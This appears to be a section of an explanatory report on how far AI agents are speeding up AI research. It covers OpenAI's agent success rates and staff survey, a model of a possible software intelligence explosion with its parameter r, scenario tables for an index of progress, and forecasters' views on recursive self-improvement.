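OpenAI followed up in November with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Between March and October, its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI warns that part of the rise may be due to changes in which tasks people delegate. For particular kinds of work, the rates differ widely:

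| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training or evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving systems | 25% |

In the September report, people stepped in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agent completed successfully.

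Research ideas still come mostly from people. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every core idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they worked out some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one researcher credited Codex with key insights. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still attributed all the ideas to people.

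An OpenAI survey provides a rough check on METR's estimate. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of its compute. If research output were proportional to team size, 60% of a team with agents would match the full team without them, so the agents would multiply output by about 1.7. The same calculation for compute gives 1.4. Output probably grows less than proportionally with either, which would make both figures too high. They are still close to what METR inferred for a different company using a different method, and far below 8 or 12.

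OpenAI's results have changed much less than its activity. Agents' working time per researcher grew 11-fold between May and October, but progress on OpenAI's index was 16.4 points a year, only 17% more than Epoch AI's figure of 14. Some of the effect may show up later, since a model released in September is based on research done months earlier.

### Whether the gains can feed on themselves

A speed-up by a constant factor only brings later progress forward. The more dramatic possibility is that better models do better research, which produces still better models, at an ever faster pace. Forecasters call this a software intelligence explosion if it happens without more chips. The usual model of it has one central parameter, *r*:

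$$\text{efficiency} \propto (\text{cumulative research effort})^{r}$$

*r* is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose that AI systems do all the research, and that doubling their efficiency doubles the amount of research they do each month. Progress then keeps speeding up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Each doubling of cumulative effort takes 13% less time than the one before if *r* is 1.2, and 15% more if *r* is 0.8. Ho reports that published estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1.

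He describes two corrections that pull in opposite directions. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson pointed out that the estimates assume efficiency grows 3× a year. Ho's own best guess is 10×, which would raise *r*. But research effort doesn't deserve credit for gains that depend on larger training runs, and these would stop if compute stopped growing. Starting from an estimate of 1, the arithmetic on a logarithmic scale is:

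| Assumption | *r* |
|---|---|
| 3× a year, all due to research | 1.0 |
| 10× a year, all due to research | 2.1 |
| 10× a year, half of it dependent on larger runs | 1.05 |
| 10× a year, three-quarters of it dependent on larger runs | 0.5 |

The answer depends on a share that nobody has measured at frontier scale. In the small experiments described earlier, it was around 90% for architectures and training methods, but those experiments hardly tested data. If better data drives most of the progress, as Millidge argues, compute may be a weaker bottleneck. Ho thinks better RL environments alone could conceivably cause an explosion. AI researchers might also find methods that help a lot at large scale even though they look poor in small tests. Ho replies that this is probably hard, or people would have found more of them.

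After looking into it, he thinks an explosion is less likely than he did before, but he doesn't rule it out, which seems about right. METR's finding doesn't settle the matter either, because Anthropic's compute was growing throughout the period. A test of the compute bottleneck would have to check whether efficiency still improved as fast at a laboratory whose compute had stopped growing.

### How one driver changes a forecast

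The choice of driver makes a large difference within a few years. Take an ECI that rises 15 points a year, or 45 points in three years. Ho and colleagues' estimate of the return to compute is about 9 points per tenfold increase. Fivefold growth in training compute is then worth 6.3 points a year, and a 3× yearly gain in pretraining efficiency is worth 4.3. The remaining 4.4 points go to RL, reasoning and everything else. Changing one or two of these at a time gives:

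| Scenario | Gain after three years |
|---|---|
| All drivers continue | 45 points |
| Training compute grows 2× a year instead of 5× | 34 |
| The same, and half of the efficiency gain depends on growing compute | 31 |
| RL, reasoning and the rest add nothing more | 32 |
| AI assistance raises the efficiency gain from 3× to 9× a year | 58 |
| Compute slows to 2× a year, efficiency rises to 9× | 47 |
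| The same, and half of the efficiency gain depends on growing compute | 40 |

If growth in compute slows, and half of efficiency gains slow with it, AI progress would be about a year behind the trend by the end of 2029. If AI assistance doubles progress in algorithms, measured on a logarithmic scale, AI progress would be almost a year ahead.

The split in the first row is an assumption. It fits the estimates for 2026 in the previous section, but progress in 2025 relied much less on compute. The return of 9 points could also be far from the true value. At half that value, slower compute growth would mean a loss of 5 points instead of 11, and more of the baseline would come from RL and reasoning. The table also treats the drivers as additive, although better pretraining makes RL more productive.

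### What forecasters expect

Ord's case for a slowdown rests on the rising cost of RL and inference. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's measure, also gives a slowdown in 2026–27 as its best guess, but notes that developers used RL to make models much better with a fraction of total training compute, and might find another way to do so. The public index hadn't slowed by September 2026, which is evidence against an early slowdown, though a revival of pretraining could have postponed one.

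Pachocki, writing for OpenAI, suggests that an "avalanche" of fundamental algorithmic advances in pretraining is conceivable as early as 2027, like the sudden run of results in mathematics. He reasons that deep learning researchers have often missed simple insights for years. He partly concedes that the comparison is weak in one respect, since a mathematician can check a proof by reading it, but testing a new training method takes experiments, and the decisive ones are large. On the scale used above, a single tenfold gain in pretraining efficiency is worth 9 points, or about seven months of ordinary progress, so it would take several such gains to change the outlook on their own.

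The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, goes further in its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI systems take over AI research and progress becomes explosive. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz considers METR's twofold speed-up several months ahead of that timeline. He also quotes Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead most internal research by mid-2027, and that research could plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of that year. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

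However, automating research may not lead to explosive progress, though forecasters who extrapolate trends in automation often assume it will. Ho gives about a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a single year. At 9 points per order of magnitude, that would be a gain of 45 points, which would take three years at the current rate.

Sceptics doubt that progress will keep accelerating, or that the speed-up will carry over to ordinary work. Nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's acceleration is a one-time gain from large-scale RL, in which case the pace should stay at its new level. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, told Patel that models are held back by their weakest skills. Each new model impresses people for about a month before they notice where its judgment fails, and this cycle may repeat more times than anyone expects.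 Charlie O'Neill, who runs model training at the company Baseten, thinks the outcome depends on how close today's training recipe is to the best learning algorithm that could run on a chip. If it is already close, even millions of automated researchers would find little left to improve.
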